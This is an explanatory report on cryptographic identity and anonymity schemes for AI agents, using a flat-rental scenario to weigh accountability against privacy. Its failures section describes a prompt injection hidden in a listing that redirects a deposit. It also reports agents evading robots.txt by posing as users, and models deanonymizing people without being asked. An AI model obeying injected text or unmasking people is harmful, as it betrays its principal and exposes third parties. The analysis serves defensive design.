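David Chaum proposed *blind signatures* in 1982 and described a wider system of anonymous credentials in 1985. A blind signature lets someone sign a message without seeing it, much as a person could sign the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper and mark the sheet inside.

One version uses RSA, a common signature method. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, modulo N, gives back the original number. With unrealistically small values, N = 55, e = 3 and d = 27, Ana's agent could get a signed token as follows:

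1. The agent picks a random token, 9, and a random blinding number, 2. It sends the issuer 9 × 2³ = 72, which is 17 modulo 55.
2. The issuer checks that Ana is a customer, raises 17 to the power 27 and returns the result, 8.
3. The agent divides 8 by its blinding number and gets the signature, 4.
4. Later, the agent shows a website the token 9 and the signature 4. The website calculates 4³ = 64, which is 9 modulo 55, so the signature is valid.

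The division works because signing turns the 2³ in the blinded number back into 2.

The issuer has seen 17 and 8, while the website has seen 9 and 4. They learn nothing by comparing records, because the token 21 with the blinding number 3 would also have produced 17, and every other usable token has a blinding number that does the same. As Patton (2026) points out in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, this secrecy doesn't depend on how powerful anyone's computer is. A future quantum computer could forge such tokens but still couldn't link them to the people who obtained them. (Real systems use a number N of more than 600 digits. They also encode the token before signing, since otherwise anyone could pick the signature 4 and calculate a matching token.)

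### Privacy Pass

In 2024 the IETF published standards for Privacy Pass, a system built on tokens of this kind. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes how it could limit requests from AI agents. Applied to Ana, it has four roles:

- The *client* is Ana's agent, which creates and blinds the tokens.
- The *attester* is Flatfinder, which knows Ana as a customer and vouches that she may have, say, 100 tokens an hour.
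- The *issuer* signs the blinded tokens for anyone the attester vouches for.
- The *website* is the booking platform. It accepts a token if the signature is valid and it has never seen the token before.

Flatfinder has a reason to enforce the limit, because an issuer that finds Flatfinder too generous can stop trusting it. But neither Flatfinder nor the issuer can tell which tokens are Ana's when the platform receives them.

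Privacy Pass doesn't enforce R2, the limit of three requests per landlord per day. If Ana gets 30 tokens for ten landlords, her agent can spend all 30 on one of them. If she gets three tokens and reuses them with every landlord, two landlords who receive the same token can tell they are dealing with the same person. The issuer also has to sign every token separately and can't revoke the tokens of an agent that misbehaves.

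### Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials

In 2001, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya presented a practical credential that its holder can show many times. The holder gives a zero-knowledge proof that she has the issuer's signature, without revealing the signature itself. She makes each proof with new random numbers, so nobody can tell that two proofs came from the same person. By itself, this would let Ana's agent send a landlord a thousand requests that seemed to come from a thousand people.

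Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, add a limit. Their scheme, known as ARC, gives the agent a credential for a secret number s. Each time the agent shows the credential, it also sends a tag:

tag = (1 / (s + n)) · T

Anyone can calculate T, a point on a mathematical curve, from a public description of the situation. For R2, the description would be the landlord and the date. The counter n starts at 0 and must stay below the limit, so with a limit of three it can be 0, 1 or 2.

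Suppose s is 5 and the arithmetic is modulo 17. Then 1 divided by 5 is 7, because 5 × 7 = 35, which is 1 modulo 17.

| Request | n | s + n | 1 / (s + n) | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 7T |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3T |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 5T |

The agent sends each tag with a commitment that hides the counter n. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer approved a credential for s, that the tag is computed from s and n, and that n is below three. The platform checks the proof and looks for the tag in its list for that landlord and date.

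For a fourth request, the agent could set n to 3 and get a new tag, 15T, but it couldn't prove that n was below 3. Reusing 0, 1 or 2 would produce a tag already on the list. The platform would reject the request either way. A repeated tag reveals that two requests came from the same credential, but not whose credential it is.

Another landlord has a different T, so the agent's tags for the two landlords look unrelated. The next day every T changes, and the agent can send three more requests without getting a new credential. Copying the agent doesn't get Ana more requests, because ten copies with the same s still have only three valid tags between them. The copies need to share a counter. If two of them both use n = 0, the platform rejects an honest request and can link the two requests. An agent that loses its counter in a crash has the same problem.

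The landlord can't check any of this himself, because whoever checks an ARC credential needs the issuer's secret key. The booking platform would probably have to issue and check the credentials, and the landlord would have to trust its count.

With numbers of realistic size, no present-day computer can work backwards from a tag to s + n, but a large quantum computer could. In the example, it would recover 5, 6 and 7, and these consecutive numbers would show that one credential had produced all three tags. Someone who stored Ana's tags today could then link her requests years later. On July 22, 2026, the IETF's Privacy Pass group stopped work on ARC because it could not develop an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers, according to its chair's note on the page for *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and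 Wood, 2026).

### Anonymous Credit Tokens

The main surviving alternative comes from two researchers at Google. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026), a client holds a token with a hidden balance and swaps it for a new one at every use. The unlinkability doesn't depend on limits to computing power, so it should survive quantum computers. If the booking platform issued the tokens, Ana's agent would use them like this:

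1. The agent picks a random serial number and sends the platform a commitment to it. The platform signs the commitment together with a balance of three credits.
2. To send a viewing request, the agent reveals the serial number. It proves in zero knowledge that the platform signed a token with this number and that the balance covers the price of one credit.
3. The agent also sends a commitment to a new serial number and the remaining balance of two, with a proof that the subtraction is right.
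4. The platform checks that it has never seen the old serial number, records it, and signs the new commitment. The agent now has a token worth two credits.

The signed replacement is the *refund*. The platform learns that somebody spent one credit, but not how many were left or which earlier request came from the same agent. After three requests the balance is zero, and the agent can't prove that it has a credit left for a fourth. Everything the agent does with a token draws on the same balance, so to enforce R2 the platform would have to issue a separate token for each landlord.

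A platform can block a misbehaving agent, without finding out who it is, by withholding the refund. If the agent sends a landlord a message full of malicious links, the platform records the old token's serial number but doesn't sign a new token. The agent can't reuse the old token, so it is shut out. *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Schlesinger's slides for an IETF meeting in November 2025, lists this ability among the reasons to prefer the scheme to ARC.

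However, the platform has to notice the problem before it signs the refund. If a landlord discovers a week later that a payslip was forged, the agent has already moved on to a token that nobody can connect with the forgery. Cloudflare also warns that an attack may become visible only across many requests, and suggests deducting more credits for suspicious requests so that a persistent attacker runs out sooner. That seems better than cutting off an agent over one odd message, which might come from an honest user.

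Swapping tokens also limits an agent to one request at a time, so ten copies of Ana's agent would have to queue. The block lasts only until the agent gets another token, so somebody still has to make sure that Ana can't simply ask for one.

### Signed bots and anonymous bots

Websites already try to recognise automated visitors, or bots. Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare described the usual methods at an IETF meeting in July 2025, according to the minutes. A site can read the name a bot gives, but anyone can copy it. The site can also check the bot's internet address, but then the bot's operator has to publish its addresses and keep the list current.

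The IETF set up the Web Bot Auth working group in October 2025 to find something better. The *WG Action* notice describes the aim as letting bots prove they belong to a particular company, developer or product. In the leading design, the operator publishes a public key under its domain name, and the bot signs its requests with the matching secret key. If Ana's agent used this method, the booking platform would know a request came from Flatfinder. Cloudflare supports signatures that identify a company like Flatfinder but thinks using them to identify that company's individual customers would be an unacceptable risk to privacy. So the platform could block Flatfinder, but it couldn't count Ana's requests separately.

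Signed identity also makes it easy for websites to block bots for bad reasons. According to the IETF's notes, participants at the group's November 2025 meeting discussed websites that might block Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products. Schlesinger called that a bad outcome. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot that is meant to check the price an anonymous shopper would see but has to identify itself first. Alissa Cooper expected commercial companies to cope and was more concerned about independent groups with little money.

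Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a way for a site to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones without learning which bot is which. An April 2026 version used ARC. The July version uses credit tokens within a larger design called MoLE, which Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) set out in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*. The design calls the party that vouches for a client an *anchor* and the party that controls access to a site a *moderator*. Ana's bank might be the anchor and the booking platform the moderator:

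1. The bank checks that Ana meets its policy and gives her agent a signed *endorsement*.
2. On its first visit, the agent proves in zero knowledge that it holds an endorsement from an anchor the platform accepts. The proof includes a number that is always the same for this endorsement, this platform and this period, so a second attempt to use the endorsement fails.
3. The platform gives the agent a credential with a usage limit.
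4. The agent spends from that credential on later visits.

The general-purpose proof in step 2 is slow and large, so the agent makes it once and then uses the faster, smaller credit tokens. Step 2 also makes a block last until the next period begins, because an agent that loses its credential can't return with the same endorsement before then.

According to Rescorla and Barnes, a site that accepts anonymous credentials can't keep a list of bots to admit or refuse. It also can't audit what a particular bot did over the past month, because it can't tell which requests were that bot's. And it can't confirm that a bot belongs to a service the site has hired, since that would require proof of who runs the bot. A site could recover some of this control by using many anchors with narrow policies, but each anchor would then vouch for fewer clients, so each client would be less anonymous.

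| | Signed identification (Web Bot Auth) | Anonymous Bot Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| What the site learns | Which company or product sent the request | That an accepted anchor vouched for the sender |
| Whom the site can block | One company's bots | The sender of a bad request, if it notices at once, or everyone an anchor vouches for |
| Can it limit Ana's own requests? | No, only her company's total | Yes, if she has her own endorsement |
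| Can it audit one bot over time? | Yes | No |
| Can it single out a critic's bot? | Yes | Not by means of the credential |

The anonymous design also has gaps. Two clients who use different sites can pool their allowances, so Ben could let Ana use his requests on a platform he never visits. If registration with an anchor is cheap and the checks are lax, one person can collect many credentials. Rescorla and Barnes warn that the draft has not yet had much security analysis. They found that one of MoLE's proofs seems to leave out the moderator's identity in step 2, which might prevent Ana from using an endorsement on more than one site.

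### Costs and adoption

Cloudflare timed four schemes with its own software in 2025. The table totals its figures for 1,000 requests, including issuing the tokens or credentials. VOPRF is a faster kind of single-use token that only someone with the issuer's secret key can check.

| Scheme | Server time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA | 2.7 s | 812 KB |
| VOPRF, issued in a batch | 0.16 s | 160 KB |
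| ARC | 0.74 s | 289 KB |
| Anonymous Credit Tokens | 1.8 s | 2.0 MB |

Every scheme takes at most three milliseconds of server time per request, which is trivial for a platform that receives three requests a day from Ana's agent. Credit tokens take about eleven times as much server time as VOPRF tokens, so a site would choose them for the hidden balance and the power to block. The ARC figures come from a version without the proof that n is below the limit. That proof would increase each showing from 288 bytes to 608 for a limit of three and 1,632 for a limit of 1,000, according to the size formula in the draft by Yun and colleagues, with 32 bytes per value. ARC would then be nearly as bulky as credit tokens.

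Of these schemes, only the single-use tokens of Privacy Pass are a finished standard. David Schinazi wrote in an April 2026 discussion, *Whether to advance the Extensions and Public Metadata drafts*, that Google runs an extended version of Privacy Pass in production. Anonymous Credit Tokens are at an earlier stage. Schlesinger's slides listed Cloudflare and Google as exploring them for limiting AI agents, and Chrome and Firefox as exploring similar technology for the web. Cloudflare has also published a demonstration in which an agent receives three credits and spends them one at a time to see a pizza menu.

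MoLE and Anonymous Bot Authentication were still individual proposals in July 2026. MoLE has an IETF discussion list but no working group. Its technical draft, *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), has "TODO" in place of several parts, including how keys change and most of the security analysis. Web Bot Auth has a working group, which has not ruled out anonymity. The IETF's agenda for its July 22 meeting allotted 40 minutes each to signed and anonymous identification.

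### What Ana gains and the landlord loses

With a credential of this kind, Ana's agent can ask for viewings without giving the platform a name or pseudonym. A landlord can't tell whether two requests came from the same person, as he could with a pairwise pseudonym, but he receives at most three a day from anyone with a single credential. Ana's internet address, the timing of her requests and the wording of her messages may still reveal who she is.

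Some dealings also require knowing that several messages came from the same agent. If a landlord agrees to a viewing and then receives a cancellation, he needs to know that it came from the agent that arranged the viewing. The agent could create a signing key for that conversation and use it nowhere else, which would link only the messages about the viewing.

The landlord's position is much worse if he loses money. Suppose an applicant's agent sends a forged payslip, and he turns away the other applicants and loses a month's rent. He has the messages and a valid proof that some bank vouched for the sender. A court could order the bank to name every customer with an endorsement, perhaps 100,000 people, but neither the bank nor the platform has a record of which one sent the request, and they can't work it out by combining their data. If the platform accepts several banks, the landlord may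 not know which one to ask. He might have a claim against a bank that had promised to cover such losses, but none of the drafts requires an anchor to promise that.

Anonymous credentials therefore suit viewing requests, where the usual harm is a wasted fifteen minutes and a limit prevents most of it. They are less suitable for tenancy applications or deposits, because a single forged payslip can cause harm without exceeding a limit of three. A landlord could reasonably ask for a traceable pseudonym before taking the flat off the market.

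### Attesters as gatekeepers

A website that asks for credentials has to decide which attesters it will accept to vouch for users. If most sites accept the same few companies, those companies could decide who may send an agent onto the web. Someone without a bank account, or with an agent that no large company runs, might be excluded. The danger is greater than with an ordinary login because a person refused by all the accepted attesters would be shut out of all those sites, rather than just one.

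Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that Privacy Pass tends towards this. Its attesters have to share an issuer if their clients are to be indistinguishable from one another, and an attester with strict checks gains little by sharing an issuer with one whose checks are weak. MoLE removes the need for a shared issuer. Each site chooses its own anchors, and a client proves only that one of them vouched for it. A site that accepts 20 anchors can't treat customers of a small credit union worse than customers of a large bank, because it can't tell them apart. It can also risk accepting a new anchor, since it can cut off abusive clients individually.

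Rescorla and Barnes compare anchors to the organisations that issue website certificates. Millions of sites depend on a fairly small number of these issuers, but the issuers follow common rules and a site can switch between them. This is only partly reassuring, because a handful of browser makers decide which issuers count. Rescorla and Barnes also say that a small number of anchors would be simplest for bots, which would otherwise have to register repeatedly. One of their sample policies requires a $100 payment. A commercial spammer could easily afford that, but a person looking for a cheap flat might not be able to.

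These replies are convincing about discrimination between people who have an endorsement, but they offer much less to people without one and don't stop credential checking from becoming concentrated. Schlesinger and colleagues concede that moderators benefit from size, because a moderator that serves more sites sees more behaviour and can apply one limit across all of them. The three work for Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, and Cloudflare's network already operates at that scale.

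Accepting more anchors also weakens the limit. In the MoLE design, a person's total allowance is the limit on each credential multiplied by the number of endorsements they can get. If the booking platform accepts only Ana's bank, her agent can send a landlord three requests a day. If it accepts ten anchors so that nearly everyone can find one, a person with an endorsement from each can send 30 requests a day, and the platform can't tell that the requests all come from the same person.

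## How identification and anonymity fail

Most failures of agent identity don't require anyone to break cryptography. For example, someone can collect ten endorsements and use them to send a landlord 30 requests a day. In most failures, the signatures are valid and the registry's entries are correct, but they lead to the wrong person or to nobody, or they reveal more about Ana than she agreed to.

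### Straw principals

A *straw principal* is a real person who lends, sells or is tricked into giving up their identity, so that someone else's agent is traced to them. Suppose a fraudster pays a student €100 to pass an identity service's face check, then registers 50 agents in the student's name. One agent takes a €600 deposit from Ana for a flat the fraudster doesn't own. A court order reveals the student's name, as the system's designers intended, but the student has already spent the €100 and never knew who paid it.

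He and colleagues expect this to happen in the Chinese system. They write that every real-name rule has produced a market in verified accounts, citing work from 2013 and 2016. The trade is clearly a familiar problem, but they give no figures, so its size is uncertain. Their design makes the trade cheaper, because one identity check covers any number of agents. The protections against forged registrations don't help, because the student really did register.

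A new face check for each agent would force the fraudster to go back to the student 50 times, and a cap on agents per person would force him to find more students. Neither measure stops a student who is willing to repeat the check for another €100, or one who is under threat. Investigators can at least question a straw principal, whereas if the fraudster had rented an anonymous credential, they would not have the student's name.

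### Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had more than 1.5 million of them. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals, which would be an average of roughly 88 agents each. Running many agents isn't fraud in itself, and the researchers may have missed some principals. But if a site like this ranks posts by how many agents approve of them, the ranking is a poor guide to how many people approve.

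Fake reviewers can manipulate agents' ratings. On the ERC-8004 registries, Xiong and colleagues found that reviewers they flagged as Sybils had affected the displayed reputations of 26.4% of rated agents on Ethereum, 81.4% on BNB Smart Chain and 96.2% on Base. According to *AgentValve* (2026), a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 on each chain.

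The registries that tie identities to chips or verified people try to make fakes expensive, while *AgentValve* limits what fakes can gain. Suppose three honest landlords each trust a letting agent with up to €200, and the agent turns out to be a fraudster. Even if the fraudster creates 1,000 fake agents that vouch for one another for millions, honest participants can lose no more than €600 in total, because that is the most they have agreed to risk on anyone in the group.

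This is a better basis for payments than an average score, which puts no limit on the loss. However, a patient fraudster can behave well until people trust him with more, and a newcomer to the market like Ana would start with no trust. An attacker can also take over other people's agents instead of inventing identities.

### Stolen keys and hijacked agents

A security chip stops a thief from copying the secret key of Ana's agent, but malicious software on her laptop might still get signatures from the chip. Spending limits and short expiry dates restrict the damage.

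Key theft also weakens signatures as evidence. If Ana regretted a deposit, she could claim that somebody had stolen the key, and the signature alone would not show whether she was lying. The design by He and colleagues protects registration, so that an attacker can't substitute another key for the agent's, but it leaves later theft from Ana's device out of scope.

An attacker can also hijack the agent without access to its key. A language model receives both its principal's instructions and web pages as text, and it can mistake text on a page for its principal's instructions. Attacks that exploit this are called *prompt injection*. Suppose a flat's description contains a hidden instruction to send the deposit to a stranger's account. If Ana's agent follows it, the agent signs the payment with its own key, under a genuine delegation from Ana. Hardware attestation would correctly confirm that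 the agent's software was unaltered.

He et al. argue that nobody can frame an innocent principal in their system, because nobody can attribute an action to her unless her agent's key signed it. This holds for forgery but not for hijacking. If someone hijacks Ana's agent and makes it send a payment, the agent's key still signs the payment, so the trace leads to Ana, who is the victim.

Checks on the action are more useful here than checks on identity. A monitor for R1 would block the deposit if the agent had not verified who owned the flat, and the payment company could require the receiving account to belong to that owner. The company could also ask Ana to confirm payments above a certain amount. But these checks cover only payments. Stopping the hijacked agent from sending Ana's payslips to a stranger would require a separate rule about payslips.

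### Revocation that arrives too late

When Ana discovers a theft or hijacking, she can withdraw her agent's permission. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide what happens next into six stages:

1. The issuer of the permission records the revocation.
2. It queues a message about it.
3. A receiving server acknowledges the message.
4. That server stores the revocation.
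5. Every *gateway*, the software that lets an agent's calls through to a tool, starts refusing the agent.
6. None of the agent's further calls has any effect.

A system may report success at the third or fourth stage while the agent is still working. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on 16 rented servers with eight gateways. Two receiving servers passed revocations on to four gateways each. The researchers cut the connection between one receiving server and its gateways, then revoked the agent's permission. The server acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways did not receive it. Of 225 calls made afterwards, 112 went through and changed files or database records. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused all 225.

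The result was the same in 30 repetitions on each of two separate sets of servers. The researchers had assigned 112 of the calls to the four gateways they cut off, so the share of about one half does not estimate how often revocation fails in practice. The experiment shows the consequences of such a fault, but nobody has measured how common it is.

In another test, a live agent could react to each refusal or success. When revocation worked, the agent made 31 further calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the connection cut, it made 344 calls over 20 runs, which all went through and produced 145 changes.

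Liu and colleagues propose a stricter test of completion. Ana would see "revoked" only after every gateway on a fixed list had confirmed the change and independent records showed that no call had taken effect during a set period. They compared this test with simpler rules on eight cases. The revocation was complete in only one. A rule that relied on the fourth stage wrongly reported completion in the other seven. A rule that relied on the gateways' confirmations did so in five, and the full test did so in none. The eight cases came from the researchers' own test set, so the results check the logic more than they predict performance.

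The full test covers only the gateways on the list and only the chosen period. It also can't get information to a disconnected gateway. A gateway could refuse every agent once it had been out of contact for a minute, but then a network fault would block honest agents too. That seems acceptable for a deposit, but probably not for a viewing request.

He and colleagues say that revocation in their system takes effect at an agent's next call, because services check a fresh proof each time. The experiments suggest that this is true only if the service also has up-to-date information about which credentials are still valid.

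### Agents that register nowhere

A registry can't revoke an agent that never registered, and under present law, binding an agent in the Chinese system is voluntary. Compliance with robots.txt, a file in which websites ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, is also voluntary. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong et al., 2026) cites several studies in which AI bots widely ignored the file, and notes that Cloudflare observed the AI search company Perplexity getting round it by posing as ordinary users.

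Kang and colleagues tested whether a website could recognise agents without their cooperation. They built a site with five small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the mouse pointer is over a panel. Human volunteers, three conventional web crawlers and six agent products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, visited the site. It recorded how each visitor set up its connection, how its requests were spaced, and how it moved the mouse and typed.

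A simple classifier that combined four of these features identified the type of visitor correctly every time. Its F1 score was above 0.6 after only three requests. But the test used one website that the researchers controlled, and the classifier may do worse against an agent whose developer wants it to pass for a person. The method also identifies only the product, not whom it is acting for, so a booking platform could learn that a visitor was using ChatGPT but not whether the visitor was Ana or a fraudster.

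Companies have a similar problem with agents that employees run without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes software that looks for such agents on office computers. The software can't detect agents that run entirely in the cloud or inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one.

The most reliable remedy is to ask for credentials wherever refusing an agent that lacks them would matter. A fraudster's unregistered agent can't collect a deposit if the payment company requires the recipient's identity. It can still waste landlords' time with viewing requests, especially by ordinary email.

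### Pooled records and small crowds

Ana may lose her privacy even when every agent is registered and every signature is genuine. If her agent shows the same identifier everywhere and services pool their records, they can link the name the payment company holds to a landlord's knowledge that she works nights.

Palakodety (2025), in *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers*, describes this danger for numbers that people keep for life, such as US Social Security numbers. These become "universal join keys", which let anyone with two databases match the same person in both. Palakodety proposes letting people generate a separate identifier for each service, or even for each interaction. They would register only a hash that commits them to the whole set, and prove in zero knowledge that an identifier belongs to an approved person who is not on a blocklist. An identifier leaked one year would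 then not help anyone track the person the next year. The paper sketches the cryptography but doesn't test it.

Separate identifiers help much less if the messages themselves are distinctive. Privacy researchers use the term *anonymity set* for everyone who could be behind an action, given what an observer knows. Suppose Ana lives in a city of one million people, and her agent mentions three facts about her:

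- She wants to live near the hospital, as 1 in 20 people do.
- She works there, as 1 in 50 do.
- She plays the cello, as 1 in 100 do.

If these traits are independent of one another, the number of people who share all three is

1,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 10

Each trait fits at least 10,000 people, but the combination fits about ten. One more independent trait, shared by 1 in 10, would leave one person.

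Real traits are often related, which makes the set larger. If half of the hospital's staff want to live nearby, instead of 1 in 20, the same three facts leave about 100 people. An observer who knows that someone works at the hospital learns little from hearing that she wants to live nearby.

A few ordinary facts can still be enough to single a person out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two older results: postcode, birth date and gender singled out 87% of the US population, and four combinations of place and time singled out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Four viewing appointments also give four combinations of place and time, but to put a name to them, an observer would need another set of records to compare them with, such as phone locations.

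### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides what Ana and her agent write to each other, but anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi, can still see the size, direction and timing of each packet. An agent that searches the web, waits for a tool and then sends back a file produces a different pattern of packets from one that only writes text.

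Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tested how much the patterns in encrypted traffic reveal about an agent. They prompted 50 agents to perform their main functions, recorded the encrypted traffic, and counted the packets and the amount of data in each short slice of time. A neural network trained on these counts identified the agent with 86.7% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.866. It recognised the kind of activity, such as web search or image generation, with 94.1% accuracy. When the traffic also included agents that were not in the training data, the median F1 score stayed above 0.80.

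The researchers then tried to guess people's occupations from the agents they used, reasoning that a programmer and a doctor would choose different ones. They sorted occupations into 12 groups and allowed three guesses per person, so random guessing among equal groups would succeed 25% of the time.

| People | Correct group among three guesses |
|---|---|
| 3,306 simulated users in jobs that suit language models | 73.9% |
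| 5,538 simulated users in all occupations | 58.9% |
| 49 real users | 69.1% |

The result for real users suggests that an eavesdropper could succeed, but it is based on a small group's preferences among agents, which are weaker evidence than a long recording of their actual traffic would have been.

A larger study, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026), recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten language models. Its classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy from packet data alone, and identified which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as a summary or a mathematics problem, with 76.7% accuracy. For teams of agents working on one of ten kinds of task, it identified the task with up to 90.7% accuracy, and the task was still recognisable from a single member's traffic.

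These figures are probably higher than an eavesdropper would achieve on the open internet. The classifier always chose from a list that contained the right answer, and the researchers assumed that the start and end of each conversation were known. They also ran fairly small models on their own server, where the traffic was cleaner than on a busy home connection.

An agent's traffic may also reflect the kind of person behind it. In *PersonaFingerprint* (2026), AI agents browsed real websites while playing fifteen different personas. The researchers trained a model only to recognise which website an agent was visiting, but its internal representations also contained information about the persona. A small classifier added on top beat a baseline with random features by about 20 to 30 percentage points. The personas were simulated, so it is not yet known how well this works on people.

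An internet provider usually knows its customer's name already. Traffic analysis also reveals what the customer is doing, for example that Ana is using one agent for a medical problem and another to find a flat. Zhang and colleagues list the possible defences: adding dummy packets, sending data in batches, or delaying packets to disguise the pattern. All of them use extra bandwidth or time, and nobody has compared them thoroughly for agents.

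### Identification by inference

Identifying someone from scattered clues used to take an expert many hours. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether AI agents could do it without special software. They began with a known attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. An agent received a few of one person's ratings, with some of the scores and dates slightly wrong, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous users. With two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 79.2% of cases and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 in 53.3%. The specialised method from the original attack succeeded in 56.0%, or 60.2% when it tolerated larger errors in the dates. With eight ratings, all the methods succeeded at least 97% of the time.

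Ko and colleagues also built a benchmark, InferLink, to test whether agents identify people without being asked. Each test had two tables of ten records. One of the tables was anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. In the harmless version, the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In another version, the user asked the agent to find anyone who appeared in both tables, and in a third, the user named a target.

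| | Claude 4.5 | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the person after a harmless question | 77% | 13% | 40% |
| Identified the person when asked to find a match | 92% | 85% | 48% |
| Identified the person when given a target | 98% | 85% | 72% |

The first row is the most worrying for Ana, because if a platform asked a language model to summarise its customers' habits, the model might identify a customer without being asked to. However, the tables were tiny and artificial, and matching would be harder in a real database with many similar people.

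When models were asked a harmless question, an instruction to protect privacy reduced the identification rate to 7% or less for all three. When the user named a target, the instruction cut Claude's identification rate from 98% to 3%, but also cut its task completion rate from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's completion rate fell only from 87% to 82%.

Lermen and colleagues removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. They then asked an agent with web access to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their accounts to their real names are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. But the method cost $1 to $4 per person, so someone letting a flat could afford to try it on every applicant.

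In the latest study, *AgentDoxx* (October 2026), Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to public web pages. The best models named the right person in about 48% of cases. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download, identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, from what they had learned in training.

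The usual remedy is to black out names of people, places and organisations. Wen and Li tried this on a sample of interviews that models had previously identified, and at least one model still succeeded on 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Telling the models to respect privacy worked best, reducing accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. Yet in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search, so whoever keeps the search records could read it there.

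Everyone in that test had a public web page, so Ana may be harder to identify if she has little about herself online. The best protection is for her agent to write less. A landlord has to know some things before he rents to her, such as when she wants to move in and perhaps whether she can pay, but he doesn't need to know why she likes the neighbourhood. If the agent also encrypts its messages so that only the landlord can read them, the platform has fewer clues to who she is.

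### How finely to record what an agent does

Ana is harder to profile if her agent leaves few records, but a landlord who has lost money wants many records. For the Chinese system, He and colleagues chose one proof per call. Other designers could require only one per session, or add a signature to every message.

Suppose Ana's agent logs in to the booking platform at 18:00 and leaves at 18:40. In that time it makes five calls (four viewing requests and one deposit payment) and writes 12 messages.

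| Setting | Signed records | What an investigator can prove | What someone building a profile gains | When revocation can take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | 1 | The agent logged in at 18:00 | The evenings when Ana is searching | At the next login |
| Per call | 5 | It made these requests and this payment at these times | Which landlords she approached, and in what order | At the next call |
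| Per message | 17 | It also wrote these exact words | Her budget, working hours and reasons for moving | At the next call |

Only the last setting would prove that the agent had lied about Ana's salary. But its signed messages would also be valuable to a data broker or a thief, because the signatures let any buyer confirm that the messages are genuine. If unsigned messages leaked, Ana could deny having sent them.

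Storing records for longer can also make fraud easier to trace, but it weakens anonymity. If a fraud comes to light two months after the deposit, a platform that deletes its records after 30 days has already destroyed the evidence. But two months of records contain more viewings, and each one makes Ana's anonymity set smaller. He et al. acknowledge that the proofs their services keep form a "distributed, subpoenable metadata corpus by design".

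The conflict is less severe if the agent uses a different key for each landlord, because a landlord's signed records then link only messages that he received anyway. The platform could also store only a commitment to each signed message, while Ana and the landlord keep the text, which the landlord could reveal in a dispute. If both of them deleted their copies, an investigator couldn't get the text from the platform.

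The level of detail can also vary with the stakes. One proof per session seems enough for browsing, and one per call for viewing requests. Statements about income and anything involving a deposit should have a signature on every message. Somebody still has to decide in advance which actions need the detailed record, but a fraud can begin with an ordinary viewing request.

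## Whether agents should have to be identifiable

A government could respond to these failures with a law requiring every agent to be *identifiable*, meaning that a court could trace its actions to a person or company. Landlords and platforms would not necessarily learn who that person or company was. Companies that sell identity software for agents tend to favour a broader rule. According to He and colleagues, leading vendors treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. Their products tie each agent to a verified person or organisation and let its operator monitor it continuously. The vendors profit from this view, and He and colleagues cite their material only as evidence of what the industry does.

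### The argument for a legal duty

The case for such a law has five premises:

1. Agents will cause some harm that prevention misses.
2. The victims need a remedy, such as compensation.
3. A remedy needs a definite legal person to provide it.
4. Only a path from the harmful act to a person supplies one.
5. Voluntary schemes leave out the agents most likely to do harm.

If all five are true, there is a strong case for making identification compulsory.

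The claim that a remedy depends on tracing an act to a person is what He and colleagues call the *ex-post attribution thesis*. They compare four ways to hold an agent accountable:

- *Transparency*: operators or the public can watch what the agent does.
- *Reputation*: the agent has a lasting public record that others can consult.
- *Prevention*: permissions and other controls block harmful actions.
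- *Attribution*: a reliable path leads from a harmful action to a definite legal person, and it opens only through legal process.

Suppose a fraudster's agent takes Ana's €600 deposit for a flat the fraudster doesn't own. Ana can sue only if there is attribution, meaning that the agent can be traced to the person responsible for it. Perfect transparency would let her read everything the agent ever wrote, but she still might not learn whom to sue. A bad rating would warn the next applicant but wouldn't return Ana's money. Preventing the fraud would have been best, but prevention failed.

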